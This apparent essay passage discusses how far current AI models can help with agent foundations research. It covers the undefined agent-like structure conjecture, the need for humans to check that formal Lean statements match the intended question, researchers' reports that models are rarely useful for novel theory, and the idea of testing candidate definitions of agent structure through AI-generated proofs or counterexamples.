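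Unlike established mathematical problems, the agent-like structure conjecture has no exact statement. Altair's template leaves the degree of agent structure undefined, so a model has nothing to prove yet. A Lean certificate establishes that a formal statement is true, but people still have to check that the statement expresses the intended question. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this check for the October results. For an established problem, mathematicians can compare the formal version with the original, but the conjecture has only informal versions, which disagree with one another. The essay *Agent foundations* observes that a theorem in classical mathematics is valid whether or not it reflects anything real. To be useful, a theorem about agent structure also needs definitions that fit the systems people are worried about.

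Researchers who have tried AI on such questions report much the same division. In the 2026 discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a collaborator of the alignment researcher David Lorell said that Lorell tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were best at finding known facts, and could occasionally complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, they were "almost always useless". A participant who was testing two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, later said that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was still unclear whether they were better at new theory. OpenAI used a newer model than Sol for its ten proofs, so this assessment may already be out of date. In another discussion, *What kind of alignment research do you hope to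 speed up anyway?*, a participant said that AI was nowhere near useful for finding good formal representations of world models.

Proof-finding systems can also disprove assumptions that a future theorem might need. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says, roughly, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. A proof that competence requires a large amount of search might well have relied on this hypothesis, and would now have a false premise. The theorem of Drexler and colleagues is unaffected because it assumes only the weaker claim that $P \ne NP$.

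Some questions about agent structure are already precise enough, or almost, to give to an AI model, such as whether Cross's theorem extends to Turing machines and how much information a *nearly* optimal policy contains about its environment. AI could also make it cheaper to try out definitions. A researcher could propose a measure of structure, ask for a proof or a counterexample, and revise the measure if the answer was trivial. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimate, the $24,000 that paid for 1,000 hours of the fellowship would buy 24 to 240 attempts. The researcher would still have to judge whether a definition that survived this process describes agents well.
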